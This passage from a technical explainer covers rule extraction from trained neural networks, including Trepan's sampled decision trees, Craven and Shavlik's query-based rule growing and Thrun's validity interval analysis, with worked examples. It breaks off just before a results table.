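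Drawing each feature separately is a larger problem because it ignores how features depend on each other, as do the samples behind Anchors. If two yes-or-no features always match in real data and each is true half the time, they will differ in half of the drawn inputs, and the tree may use some of its tests to classify these inputs, which never occur in real data.

The thesis version reduces this problem by fitting new feature models at a node when the training examples there differ significantly from those higher in the tree. Once the tree has split on one of the two matching features, the other has only one value among the training examples in each branch, so new draws use only that value. The models still miss dependencies between features that the path hasn't tested.

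Craven measured what each part of the sampling scheme contributes by removing it, using six data sets:

- Without refitting the models at each node, fidelity hardly changed on any of them.
- With inputs drawn uniformly from the whole space, fidelity fell considerably on three.
- With no drawn inputs at all, only the training examples, fidelity also fell on three. On a data set about faults in telephone lines it rose from 89.3% to over 95%.

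The telephone data contain many known dependencies between features, and Craven concludes that the drawn inputs were misleading. Extra labels therefore help only if the inputs are realistic enough. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses a mixture of bell-shaped distributions over all the features jointly, which can represent dependencies between them. Its trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree learner, on every problem in the comparison.

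### Why a leaf can hide exceptions

In the 1995 paper, a query to the oracle can specify constraints on the features instead of a complete input. The oracle then picks one random input that meets the constraints and returns the network's label for it, so repeating the query may give a different label. Although the constraints define a region, this is a membership query rather than a subset query, because the network labels only one input from that region.

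A Trepan leaf therefore has only statistical support. Let p be the share of inputs at a node that belong to its most common class. Craven and Shavlik turn the node into a leaf once

Pr(p < 1 − ε) < δ,

with ε and δ both set to 0.05. In other words, they want 95% confidence that at most 5% of the inputs are exceptions. The test can pass even when the sample contains exceptions: with 1,000 labels, it tolerates up to 38.

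The thesis version is stricter and requires a sample with no exceptions. It needs z²(1 − ε)/ε labels, where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For ε = 0.05 this gives 52 labels, slightly fewer than the 59 from the exact calculation in the previous section, because the formula is approximate. With 52 labels, a region with 5% exceptions would pass about 7% of the time. In practice, the samples are much larger. If 10,000 labels all agree, the exception rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only for inputs drawn from Trepan's own feature models.

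Other leaves exist only because the tree reached its size limit. They take the majority class of their sample, however mixed the sample is. A rule read from any leaf is therefore only a candidate until a subset query proves it.

Craven had used subset queries in an earlier algorithm. He chose membership queries for Trepan because they take less computation and work with almost any model, and because the available methods for checking whole regions might confirm only very narrow rules.

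### The 1995 experiment

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients); recognizing promoters, the DNA sequences that start the reading of a gene (468 examples); recognizing DNA that codes for proteins (20,000 examples); and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes (435 members). The networks had at most one hidden layer. Trepan considered at least 1,000 inputs before each split, and its trees were limited to 15 internal nodes. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik trained trees directly on the data with C4.5, a widely used tree learner. They measured accuracy and fidelity on test examples that they had not used to train the networks or build the trees.

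| Data set | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Internal nodes, Trepan | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

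Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. This suggests that a tree learner finds better rules with the network's labels than from the original data alone. The trees were 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks.

Trepan's trees also had fewer nodes, but the nodes were more complicated. If each feature listed in an m-of-n test is counted, Trepan's promoter trees contained 23.8 features on average, compared with 11.2 for C4.5. For protein coding, Trepan's trees were still much smaller by this count, with 36 features compared with 155 for C4.5.

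The share of the networks' mistakes that the trees repeat can also be calculated from these figures. On promoters, the tree and the network disagree on 14.3% of the examples, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right each time. The network is 3.0 points more accurate, so it alone is right on 8.65% of examples and the tree alone on 5.65%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of examples in total. Subtracting the 5.65% that the tree gets right leaves 3.75%, so the tree repeats 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. A fidelity of 86% or 92% can therefore mislead someone who wants to use the rules to find a network's errors.

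### Ensembles and networks trained by others

The thesis experiments used larger samples and trees, and fidelity ranged from 89.1% on promoters to 96.8% on voting. Trepan was again more accurate than C4.5 on every data set. However, on a task about English syllable stress, an improved version of another learner that uses m-of-n tests was more accurate than Trepan, at 85.3% to 83.9%.

The models for the telephone data were ensembles of 20 networks, with about 10,800 weights and biases per ensemble on average. Trepan worked on them unchanged because it uses only the labels they assign. Its trees had 9.5 internal nodes on average and were 63.3% accurate, compared with 65.3% for the ensembles and 60.7% for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik also suggest using Trepan on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input according to the most similar stored examples.

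Craven then applied Trepan to two networks that other researchers had built. One predicted changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with five internal nodes agreed with the network about 80% of the time on whether the rate would rise or fall. This fidelity is modest, but most of the changes the network predicted were close to zero, where a small error can turn "up" into "down". Simulated trading with the tree made nearly the same profit as trading with the network.

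The other network controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether a car should stop at the next floor. A tree with four internal nodes made the same choice as the network in 89% to 92% of situations, including under traffic patterns absent from Trepan's training data. The disagreements were concentrated in situations where the network rated the two choices about equally. Fidelity counts a disagreement over a near-tie the same as a serious error, so it can understate how well a tree captures a network's behaviour.

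### Trees and other descriptions since Trepan

Fitting a simple model, usually called a surrogate, to a network's labels is now common. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists Trepan among the early examples. The paper also points out that programs that search for the best tree of a given size could be reused for extraction by replacing the true labels with the network's. The resulting tree would be the best for a finite set of inputs, but there would be no proof that it matches the network on other inputs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), which a later section covers, notes that practical extraction methods lack fidelity guarantees.

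Later papers often report fidelity close to Trepan's original range. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports fidelity between 87.6% and 91.0% on six data sets, for networks trained with a penalty that favours behaviour a small tree can imitate.

*CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) compared Trepan with five other methods on networks with two hidden layers, repeating each test 100 times. Trepan's average fidelity ranged from 41% on a data set with ten classes to 99% on a data set with two classes. The paper's own tree method ranged from 84% to nearly 100%, and an ordinary decision tree reached 100% on all eight data sets.

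The study built the trees from the test data and appears to have measured fidelity on the same data, so a large enough tree could get those perfect scores by memorizing the labels. A fair comparison of fidelity would need new inputs. Memorization would also fit what happened when the researchers added random noise to the inputs. The ordinary tree kept as few as 13% of its predictions on one data set, whereas Trepan kept at least 73% on every data set.

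Perfect fidelity on new inputs is possible when the queried model is itself made of trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reconstructs random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and the copy agrees with the original on every input. Its oracle returns counterfactuals, which are inputs similar to the submitted one but classified differently. A counterfactual is closer to the counterexample from a subset query than to a plain label. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) uses only membership queries, but assumes that the unknown function is a decision tree with a known set of features and a known depth, which normally can't be guaranteed for a neural network. It represents all such trees in one logical formula and chooses the next query using estimates of how many trees remain possible.

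A language model can also make the queries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 medical prediction models and wrote a formula to imitate each one, taking a median of 16 minutes per model. On average, the formulas explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. The figure was lowest for neural networks, at 92.3%, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest. These percentages measure how closely the numerical outputs match, while Trepan's fidelity measures how often the predicted classes match, so the two are not comparable.

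### Are the trees stable and readable?

*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) notes that decision trees are sensitive to small changes in the data they are learned from. Two tests may be almost equally good at the root, and a small change in the data can switch which one is chosen and alter everything below it. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) raises a similar concern about trees that imitate a model around a single input. Two runs could give a user different explanations of the same network.

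Drawing more inputs should make Trepan's trees more stable, because the choice of test then depends less on chance. A theorem in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* suggests that its extracted trees become more stable as the sample grows. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) obtained nearly identical trees when it retrained networks from different random starting points, but only with a strong training penalty that favoured networks small trees can imitate. Kopanja and colleagues leave comparing rule sets from repeated runs to future work, so their fidelity figures don't show how stable Trepan's rules are.

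*ReasonX* states the fidelity of each leaf separately, so the user can at least see which rules are weakest. A single average can hide a leaf that is wrong half the time if few inputs reach it.

Readability is harder to measure. Craven counted nodes and features, assuming that simpler trees are easier to understand, but did not test this with readers. One of his sample trees for protein coding has only two internal nodes, but the second tests whether at least 14 of 28 statements about three-letter DNA words are true. Expressing that test with ordinary "and" conditions would take about 40 million rules. The formulas in the medical audit had a median of 128 terms, so they can also be inspected but are far from easy to read.

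## Finding general rules with subset queries

If an oracle can answer subset queries about the network, testing a candidate rule, such as one from a Trepan leaf, takes one query. The remaining problem is choosing which rules to test.

### Searching through every condition

With n yes-or-no features, a condition can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3^n possible conditions. The puzzle that Lehmann and colleagues worked on has ten features and therefore 59,049 conditions. Thirty features give about 206 trillion, which would take more than six years to test at a million subset queries per second.

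Craven arranges the conditions in a graph. The empty condition, which covers every input, is at the top. Each step down adds a test, and the conditions at the bottom fix every feature and cover one input each. A search usually starts at the top and works down. It has to continue after finding a valid rule, because the aim is to find all, or at least most, of the maximally general ones. But it can skip everything below a valid rule, since adding tests only makes the rule narrower. Several paths can lead to the same condition ("x₁ and x₂" lies below both "x₁" and "x₂"), so the search puts the tests in a fixed order and visits each condition only once.

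El Mekkaoui and colleagues call methods of this kind "explore & test". Most of them limit the number of tests in a condition. With at most k tests, the number of conditions is

C(n,0)·2⁰ + C(n,1)·2¹ + … + C(n,k)·2^k,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i features from n, and 2^i counts the ways to set them. For 30 features:

| Most tests allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34,281 |
| 5 | about 5.0 million |
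| 10 | about 39.9 billion |
| 30 (no limit) | about 206 trillion |

Limiting the number of tests per rule saves a lot of work, but the search misses every rule that needs more tests than the limit allows. In the one-unit network from the first section, the shortest valid rules for class 1 have three tests, so a search limited to two finds no rules for that class.

Saito and Nakano used such limits in 1988 in one of the first extraction methods, built for a medical diagnosis network. They set one limit for tests that require a feature to be true and another for tests that require it to be false. They also considered only combinations of tests that occurred together in the training data.

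They had no oracle for subset queries, so they labelled two inputs for each candidate rule. In the first input, only the features that the rule requires to be true are true. In the second, the features that it requires to be false are also true. They accepted the rule if the network assigned the rule's class to the first input but not to the second. Craven shows that this test can accept an invalid rule. Suppose the valid rule is "x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃ and not x₄", and the search allows only two "not" tests. The candidate "x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃" is wrong only when x₄ is true, so it can pass because x₄ is false in both labelled inputs.

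Labels are more reliable for rejecting candidates. Any input that gets a different class refutes every condition it meets. With 30 features, one such input meets 4,060 of the 32,480 conditions that have exactly three tests, so a single label removes an eighth of them. When conditions of at most k tests are known to be enough, Angluin describes an algorithm that starts with all such conditions and uses counterexamples to remove the wrong ones. For a trained network, a subset query would still have to confirm the remaining conditions.

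The search is smaller for a single unit, because the sign of each weight shows which of a feature's two tests can help. This leaves 2^n conditions instead of 3^n. The sizes of the weights can reduce the search further. In the one-unit network, x₁ has the largest weight, so if "x₁" alone is not a valid condition, no other single test can be. Sethi and Yoo showed in 1994 that ordering the search by weight reduces the number of conditions to the order of 2^n·√(2/(πn)). For 30 features, this is about 156 million instead of 1.07 billion. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, give two advantages of extracting rules unit by unit. The search is smaller, and each candidate is easier to test.

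Sometimes no search can be quick because the list of rules it must produce is too long. For example, a unit that gives 1 when at least 15 of its 30 inputs are true has 155,117,520 maximally general rules, one for each choice of 15 inputs. A complete list of "and" conditions needs all of them, although a single 15-of-30 rule describes the same unit.

### Growing a rule from one input

The alternative is to start at the bottom of Craven's graph, with an input that the network has already labelled:

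1. Find an input of class C that no rule for C covers yet. This input is the seed.
2. Write the condition that fixes every feature at its value in the seed. The resulting rule is valid, because its region contains nothing else.
3. Pick one test and ask a subset query about the rule without that test. If the answer is yes, drop the test. If it is no, keep it.
4. Do the same for each of the other tests, then add the finished rule to the list and return to step 1.

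Each rule takes n subset queries, or 30 for a network with 30 features. One pass through the tests is enough because dropping tests only enlarges the region. If dropping a test lets in an exception, dropping it on a second pass would let in the same exception. After the pass, none of the remaining tests can be dropped, so the rule is maximally general.

The exceptions that come with "no" answers can save queries later. If a new region contains a known exception, the answer must be "no", so there is no need to ask.

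For numeric features, the loop widens ranges instead of dropping tests. Craven gives an example from Thrun's work, in which a rule starts with x₁ = 0.5 and then allows any x₁ from 0.3 to 0.5. Each proposed widening needs a subset query. If a range is too wide, any wider range that contains it is too, so repeated halving can find the limit. Ten queries can locate a lower limit between 0 and 0.5 to within 0.0005.

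The loop also needs a reliable oracle. Suppose someone replaces each subset query with labels for randomly sampled inputs and accepts a drop when none of them is an exception. Allowing for 30 decisions, each decision needs 637 labels to give 95% confidence that the final rule's exception rate is below 1%. One rule can therefore take up to 19,110 labels and may still have exceptions. The argument for a single pass also fails, because enlarging the region can lower its exception rate, even though it can't remove an exception.

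### Valiant's oracle and Angluin's algorithm

The condition-dropping loop, which needs only yes-or-no answers to subset queries, comes from learning theory. In 1984, Valiant studied how to learn an unknown formula made of groups of conditions, with "and" joining the conditions in each group and "or" joining the groups. Each group is called a term, and such a formula is equivalent to a list of if-then rules for one class. Valiant assumed a "necessity oracle" that reports whether a given term implies the formula, meaning that every input that satisfies the term also satisfies the formula. Angluin points out that this is a subset query answered with only yes or no.

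Valiant's algorithm finds its seeds by random sampling, so its result is probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability it disagrees with the formula on only a small share of inputs. Its running time depends on the number of features and the number of prime implicants, which are the conditions of the maximally general rules. A formula can have exponentially more prime implicants than terms, so even a short formula may take a long time to learn.

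Angluin showed that monotone formulas, which contain no "not", avoid this problem because such a formula has no more prime implicants than terms. She also replaced both of Valiant's oracles with equivalence queries, which supply the seeds, and membership queries, which are used to determine which tests to drop.

Her algorithm starts with an empty list of rules, which predicts 0 everywhere. Every rule it adds is valid, so the only possible counterexample to the list is an input of class 1 that no rule covers. The algorithm takes the features that are true in this input as the first condition. It can ignore the false ones, because making them true cannot change the output to 0. It then tries to drop each feature from the condition by labelling the input in which only the condition's other features are true. If this input is in class 1, so is every other input that meets the shortened condition,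 so its label answers the subset query.

For a formula with m terms over n features, the algorithm needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries, because each "no" answer leads to a new prime implicant and the last answer is "yes". It also needs at most mn membership queries, n for each rule. With ten terms and 30 features, that is at most 11 equivalence queries and 300 membership queries. The binary search by Gupta and Manoj, described earlier, could reduce the number of membership queries when the rules are short. A rule with three tests would take at most about 18 membership queries instead of 30.

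A trained network cannot answer an equivalence query directly, so random examples replace it, as described earlier. The several equivalence queries must share the allowed risk. For example, the first can take half of it, the second a quarter, and so on. To be 95% confident that the final list is wrong on less than 1% of inputs, the first four queries then need up to 368, 437, 505 and 574 labels. A query ends early if a label reveals an uncovered input.

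Finding seeds can be harder than generalizing them. Angluin proved that if the oracles answer only yes or no, learning some monotone formulas with n + 1 terms over 2n features takes at least 2^n − 1 queries, even if the learner can ask subset queries. A counterexample gives the learner an input it might otherwise have to search for among exponentially many candidates.

### The loop on the one-unit network

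The one-unit network has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and its output is 1 when the sum is above 0. Take as the seed the input in which x₁ to x₄ are true and x₅ is false. Its sum is 5, so its class is 1. The worst-case calculation answers each subset query, and the loop tries the tests in order from x₁ to x₅:

| Test to drop | Lowest sum without it | Answer | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
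| x₁ | −1 | no | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, not x₅ |
| x₂ | 1 | yes | x₁, x₃, x₄, not x₅ |
| x₃ | −3 | no | x₁, x₃, x₄, not x₅ |
| x₄ | 1 | yes | x₁, x₃, not x₅ |
| not x₅ | −3 | no | x₁, x₃, not x₅ |

The result is "if x₁ and x₃ and not x₅, then the output is 1". If the loop tries the tests in the opposite order, it first drops "not x₅", which leaves a lowest sum of 1. It then drops x₄ but has to keep the other three tests, so the same seed gives "if x₁ and x₂ and x₃, then the output is 1". Trying x₃ first gives the remaining rule, "if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then the output is 1".

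Dropping x₁ can lower the seed's sum by 6, dropping x₂, x₃ or "not x₅" can lower it by 4 each, and dropping x₄ can't lower it. The total reduction must stay below 5, so the loop can drop only one of the three tests with a reduction of 4, and it drops whichever it tries first. For a single unit, trying the tests with the smallest reductions first always gives the shortest rule that covers the seed.

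Here the order changes which rule comes first but not the final list. Each of the three rules covers some inputs that the other two miss, so the loop must find all three. It needs three seeds and 15 subset queries. A top-down search that checks every condition made up of at most three tests would need 131 queries.

For other functions, the order in which the loop tries to drop features can make the final list longer. Suppose the class is 1 when "x and y" or "not x and z" holds, and the seed has all three features true. If the loop tries to drop x first, it ends with "y and z". This rule is valid and maximally general, but the list still needs "x and y" and "not x and z", which together make it unnecessary. Dropping z first gives "x and y", and with a suitable second seed, two rules are enough.

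The order can also affect how much a rule covers. If the class is 1 when a is true or when b and c are both true, the seed with all three true can give either "a", which covers half of all inputs, or "b and c", which covers a quarter. The loop guarantees that every test in the finished rule is necessary, but the rule may not be the shortest one for its seed.

### Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method

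In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994), Craven and Shavlik applied this learning approach to trained networks. The concept to learn is the function the network computes, and the network's input features describe the examples. The method learns from training examples and from queries to the network. In *RGANN* (2010), Kamruzzaman summarizes the method as using two oracles to extract "and" rules. In the loop above, one oracle supplies inputs that may need a new rule, and the other answers the subset queries that determine how far each rule can extend.

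Craven and Shavlik gave one algorithm for "and" rules and another for m-of-n rules. In their experiments, the method was more efficient than conventional search. Such a saving can arise because, as counted above, generalizing a seed takes n queries, while a search may test millions of conditions before it reaches the first valid rule.

Finding rules faster does not make them easier to read. Craven's thesis cites the 1994 paper, along with work by Saito and Nakano, Towell and Shavlik, and Thrun, as evidence that descriptions made of "and" rules are often very large and hard to understand. The 15-of-30 unit is an extreme case because it has more than 155 million rules, even though the loop would find each one with 30 queries.

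An m-of-n rule can avoid such lists, and a subset query can test one in the same way. For a single unit, the worst case is now the lowest sum over all inputs that satisfy the condition. Consider "x₁ and at least two of (x₂, x₃, not x₅)" in the one-unit network. With x₁ true, the bias and the first weight add up to −3. Meeting at least two of the other three tests adds at least 4, so the lowest sum is 1 and the rule is valid. The shorter condition "at least three of (x₁, x₂, x₃, not x₅)" is not valid because it allows x₁ to be false while the other three tests hold, which gives a sum of 4 + 4 − 9 = −1.

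According to Craven, subset queries are easy to answer for perceptrons, which have no hidden layer, and harder for multi-layer networks. He suggested Thrun's validity interval analysis as a possible oracle for multi-layer networks. Like Gallant's range calculation, this analysis can fail to confirm a valid rule. The loop still produces only valid rules, but a rule stays narrower than necessary whenever the oracle fails to confirm that a condition could safely be dropped, and later rules may then have to cover more of the region.

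### Growing regions or splitting the space

Craven's experience with the 1994 method led him to use decision trees in Trepan. He objected to growing rules from seeds mainly because finding the next seed becomes harder as the list of rules gets longer. For example, if the only uncovered inputs lie in a region that fixes 20 yes-or-no features, they make up about one in a million of all inputs, and finding one by uniform sampling takes about a million labels on average. Training examples are a more convenient source of seeds, but once the rules cover them all, the network's behavior in the remaining regions is still unknown.

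A tree avoids this problem because it covers the whole space from the start. Trepan splits the space using sampled labels, but subset queries can guide the splitting too. For each region, ask whether all its inputs belong to class 1 and, if not, whether they all belong to class 0. Split the region on another feature only if both answers are no. In the one-unit network, this gives the following regions:

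| Region | Class | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| not x₁ | 0 | 16 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 4 |
| x₁, x₂, not x₃, not x₅ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂, not x₃, x₅ | 0 | 2 |
| x₁, not x₂, x₃, not x₅ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁, not x₂, x₃, x₅ | 0 | 2 |
| x₁, not x₂, not x₃ | 0 | 4 |

Building the tree takes 23 subset queries, compared with 15 for growing the three rules for class 1. But the tree also describes class 0 and covers all 32 inputs, so it doesn't require a separate search for missing cases.

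The rules are narrower than they need to be, because the regions of a tree can't overlap. Two of the three rules for class 1 have four tests, although three would be enough. The condition-dropping loop can shorten them afterwards. For example, it can drop "not x₃" from the third region in the table, which gives "x₁ and x₂ and not x₅". The shortened rules overlap, but they never contradict each other, because a proven rule has no exceptions.

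The two methods also give different results if they stop early. Every rule in an unfinished list of grown rules is valid, but the list makes no prediction for inputs it doesn't cover. An unfinished tree still gives every input a class, but some of its leaves may include inputs that the network classifies differently. Craven preferred the tree partly because he expected that, for many problems, no short description would match the network perfectly. A tree would let users choose between a smaller description and a more faithful one.

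Splitting can still produce very long descriptions. An exact tree with single-feature tests for the 15-of-30 unit needs about 300 million leaves, nearly twice the number of maximally general rules for class 1.

With numeric features, both methods may run forever. Suppose the network outputs class 1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 1, with both features between 0 and 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, while the regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Any box that the line crosses contains both classes, however small the box is. If every split halves the sides of these boxes, each round halves the undecided area but doubles the number of undecided boxes. After ten rounds, about 1,000 boxes are still undecided, covering about 0.1% of the space. Growing boxes from seeds leaves similar gaps along the diagonal, because a finite number of boxes can't fill a triangle. The user has to choose how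 large a gap to accept, or allow conditions such as "x₁ + x₂ is above 1", which describe the boundary directly.

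## Validity interval analysis

For networks with hidden layers, Thrun's validity interval analysis (VIA) can answer the subset queries that the condition-dropping loop needs. It assumes that a rule has an exception and works out which activations each unit could then have. If no possible activation remains for some unit, the exception cannot exist and the rule is valid. Craven describes VIA as a more general and powerful version of the range calculation that Gallant published in 1993.

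### Earlier tests

Saito and Nakano's 1988 test labels only two inputs per rule, so it can accept a rule that has exceptions elsewhere in its region.

Gallant's test covers the whole region by calculating with ranges instead of single values:

1. Give each input unit the range that the rule allows. A feature that the rule doesn't mention gets its full range.
2. Find the lowest sum of each unit in the next layer. Multiply each positive weight by the low end of its range and each negative weight by the high end, then add the products and the bias. Swap the ends to find the highest sum.
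3. Apply the transfer function to both sums. Because the function never decreases, the results are the ends of the unit's activation range.
4. Continue to the output, and accept the rule if the whole output range belongs to the rule's class.

This takes about as much arithmetic as labelling two inputs, and it never accepts a false rule. However, it combines hidden activations that can't occur together, a weakness described in the first section. It also works only forwards, so it doesn't use what an exception to the rule would imply about the hidden units and the inputs.

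### How VIA tests a rule

Thrun gives every unit an interval, called its validity interval, in which its activation must lie. Testing a rule takes five steps:

1. Set the starting intervals. The rule's condition gives the intervals of the input units. Hidden logistic units start with [0, 1], which means that nothing is known about them. The output unit gets the opposite of what the rule predicts. If the rule predicts class C and C means an output above 0.5, the output's interval is [0, 0.5].
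2. Turn the interval of each hidden and output unit into an interval for its sum by inverting the transfer function. For a logistic unit, an activation a corresponds to a sum of ln(a/(1 − a)), so activations from 0.5 to 0.9 become sums from 0 to about 2.2. Activations of 0 and 1 become minus and plus infinity, which puts no limit on the sum.
3. Forward phase: take one layer of weights and find the lowest and highest possible sum of each unit that it feeds. If this narrows the unit's interval, update it.
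4. Backward phase: for the same layer of weights, find the lowest and highest possible activation of each unit on the input side, and narrow those intervals too.
5. Do this for every layer of weights and repeat. Stop when an interval is empty, meaning that its lower end is above its upper end, or when nothing changes any more.

Steps 3 and 4 use linear programming, a standard way to find the lowest or highest value of a weighted sum when the variables must satisfy linear constraints. Let xₖ be the activations on the input side of a layer of weights. The constraints are

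aₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ bₖ for each unit k on the input side, and

a′ᵢ ≤ Σₖ wᵢₖxₖ + biasᵢ ≤ b′ᵢ for each unit i on the output side,

where [aₖ, bₖ] is the interval of unit k and [a′ᵢ, b′ᵢ] is the interval for the sum of unit i. Step 2 is necessary because the logistic function is curved, and linear programming can't handle curves. Once it has converted the intervals, every constraint is linear.

VIA is sound because each step removes only activations that conflict with the constraints. If an input were an exception to the rule, the activations it produced would satisfy all the constraints, so no step could remove them. An empty interval therefore proves that the rule has no exceptions.

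If the intervals converge without a contradiction, the result is inconclusive. The rule may have an exception, or VIA may have failed to confirm a valid rule, and VIA doesn't return a counterexample that would settle the question. Any exception must lie inside the narrowed input intervals, so a user can search for one by labeling inputs there. The rule is already proven for the rest of the region.

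Because linear programming accepts any linear constraint, VIA can test more than boxes and single thresholds. Craven mentions rules about which of several output units is the most active. An exception to such a rule is an input for which another output unit is at least as active as the unit for class C. If the output units share an increasing transfer function, this is a linear constraint on their sums, and VIA can test the other units one at a time.

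Thrun also showed how to test m-of-n rules. For the one-unit network, the condition "x₁ and at least two of (x₂, x₃, not x₅)" becomes x₁ = 1 and x₂ + x₃ + (1 − x₅) ≥ 2. Linear programming gives a lowest sum of 1, which matches the earlier hand calculation.

VIA lets a free yes-or-no feature take any value from 0 to 1, including values such as 0.5 that never occur. A network might output class 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1 but class 0 in between. The rule "always class 1" would then hold for every input that can occur, but VIA couldn't confirm it without testing x = 0 and x = 1 separately.

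### A rule that VIA proves

Suppose a network has one input x between −4 and 4 and two identical hidden units, h₁ = h₂ = σ(x), where σ is the logistic function. The output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, and a positive output means class 1. The hidden activations cancel, so the output is always 0.1 and the network always predicts class 1.

Gallant's calculation can't confirm this. Each hidden unit ranges from 0.018 to 0.982. Taking the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂ gives an output of 0.018 − 0.982 + 0.1 = −0.864, which suggests that class 0 is possible.

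VIA starts from the assumption that the output is 0 or less, which means that h₂ is at least h₁ + 0.1. Since h₂ is at most 0.982, h₁ is at most 0.882. Since h₁ is at least 0.018, h₂ is at least 0.118. Inverting the logistic function turns the limit on h₁ into x ≤ 2.01, and the limit on h₂ into x ≥ −2.01. The next round starts from this smaller range of x:

| Round | Both hidden units, forward | h₁ if the output is 0 or less | h₂ if the output is 0 or less | Resulting limits on x |
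|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 to 0.982 | at most 0.882 | at least 0.118 | −2.01 to 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.118 to 0.882 | at most 0.782 | at least 0.218 | −1.28 to 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.218 to 0.782 | at most 0.682 | at least 0.318 | −0.76 to 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.318 to 0.682 | at most 0.582 | at least 0.418 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.418 to 0.582 | at most 0.482 | at least 0.518 | at most −0.07 and at least 0.07 |

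In the fifth round, x would have to be both negative and positive, so no exception exists. With no limits on x, the contradiction would appear in the sixth round.

The output layer calculations do not use the fact that h₁ and h₂ are equal. The backward phase links the two units, because both depend on the same x and each constrains it.

VIA also succeeds on a smooth version of the small network from the first section, in which one hidden unit is on when x is true and the other when x is false. Let h₁ = σ(10x − 5) and h₂ = σ(5 − 10x), with x between 0 and 1, and let the output be h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. Class 0 would require h₁ + h₂ to be at most 0.5. Each unit is at least about 0.007, so neither could exceed about 0.493. The limit on h₁ would then force x below 0.5, while the limit on h₂ would force it above 0.5, which is a contradiction. VIA therefore confirms the unconditional rule for class 1 in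 one round, whereas Gallant's test had to split it in two.

### A rule that VIA cannot prove

In this example, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its three linear hidden units compute h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = x₁ + x₂. The output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which is always 0. The rule to test is that the output is above −0.5 for all inputs in this range.

An exception would need h₃ ≥ h₁ + h₂ + 0.5. The forward phase puts h₁ and h₂ between −1 and 1 and h₃ between −2 and 2. Since h₁ + h₂ can be as low as −2, this condition raises the lower limit of h₃ to −1.5 but doesn't narrow h₁ or h₂. In the input layer, the new limit requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1.5, but x₁ can still be −1 if x₂ is at least −0.5, and vice versa. No other interval narrows, so VIA stops without finding a contradiction.

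The method fails because it analyzes one layer of weights at a time and passes only intervals between layers. The values h₁ = −1, h₂ = −1 and h₃ = −1.5 satisfy every constraint in the output layer's linear program. No input produces these three values together, because h₃ = h₁ + h₂, so h₃ would have to be −2. The linear program contains only the interval of each hidden unit, not this equation.

Cutting the region into smaller boxes helps because less can go wrong within each box. With five cuts per side, there are 25 boxes of side 0.4. In the middle box, x₁ and x₂ lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and VIA proceeds as follows:

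1. The forward phase puts h₁ and h₂ between −0.2 and 0.2 and h₃ between −0.4 and 0.4.
2. If the output is −0.5 or less, h₃ is at least −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.1, and h₁ is at most 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1. The same upper limit holds for h₂.
3. In the input layer, x₁ + x₂ is now at least 0.1 and neither input is above 0.1, so neither can be below 0.
4. In the second round, h₃ is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. But h₁ and h₂ are at least 0, so an exception would need h₃ to be at least 0.5. This is a contradiction.

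The same argument works for the other 24 boxes, because moving the box changes h₁ + h₂ and h₃ by the same amount. Together, the 25 results prove the rule for the whole square. A grid of 16 boxes is too coarse, because with a side of 0.5 the assumption no longer narrows h₁ or h₂. With Gallant's forward ranges, the proof needs 81 boxes.

Splitting can therefore make up for some of VIA's incompleteness, but the number of boxes rises quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of ten inputs into five parts gives 9.8 million boxes.

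### What linear programming adds

Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, repeated one of Thrun's experiments with a simpler form of the method that calculates each range separately instead of using linear programming. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should be close to 1 when exactly one of them is close to 1. With rounded weights, it is:

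h₁ = σ(−4.60x₁ + 4.74x₂ + 2.74)

h₂ = σ(−3.19x₁ + 2.90x₂ − 1.50)

output = σ(−4.57h₁ + 4.65h₂ + 2.10)

One test asks what follows if x₁ is at least 0.8 and the output is at least 0.5. In the first round, the limit on x₁ keeps h₂ at or below 0.24. The output's sum must be at least 0, so h₁ can't be above 0.70. Inverting the logistic function limits the sum of h₁ to 0.87, and x₂ can then be at most 0.575. Further rounds lower this limit. The published weights give the following upper limits on x₂ for the two forms of the method:

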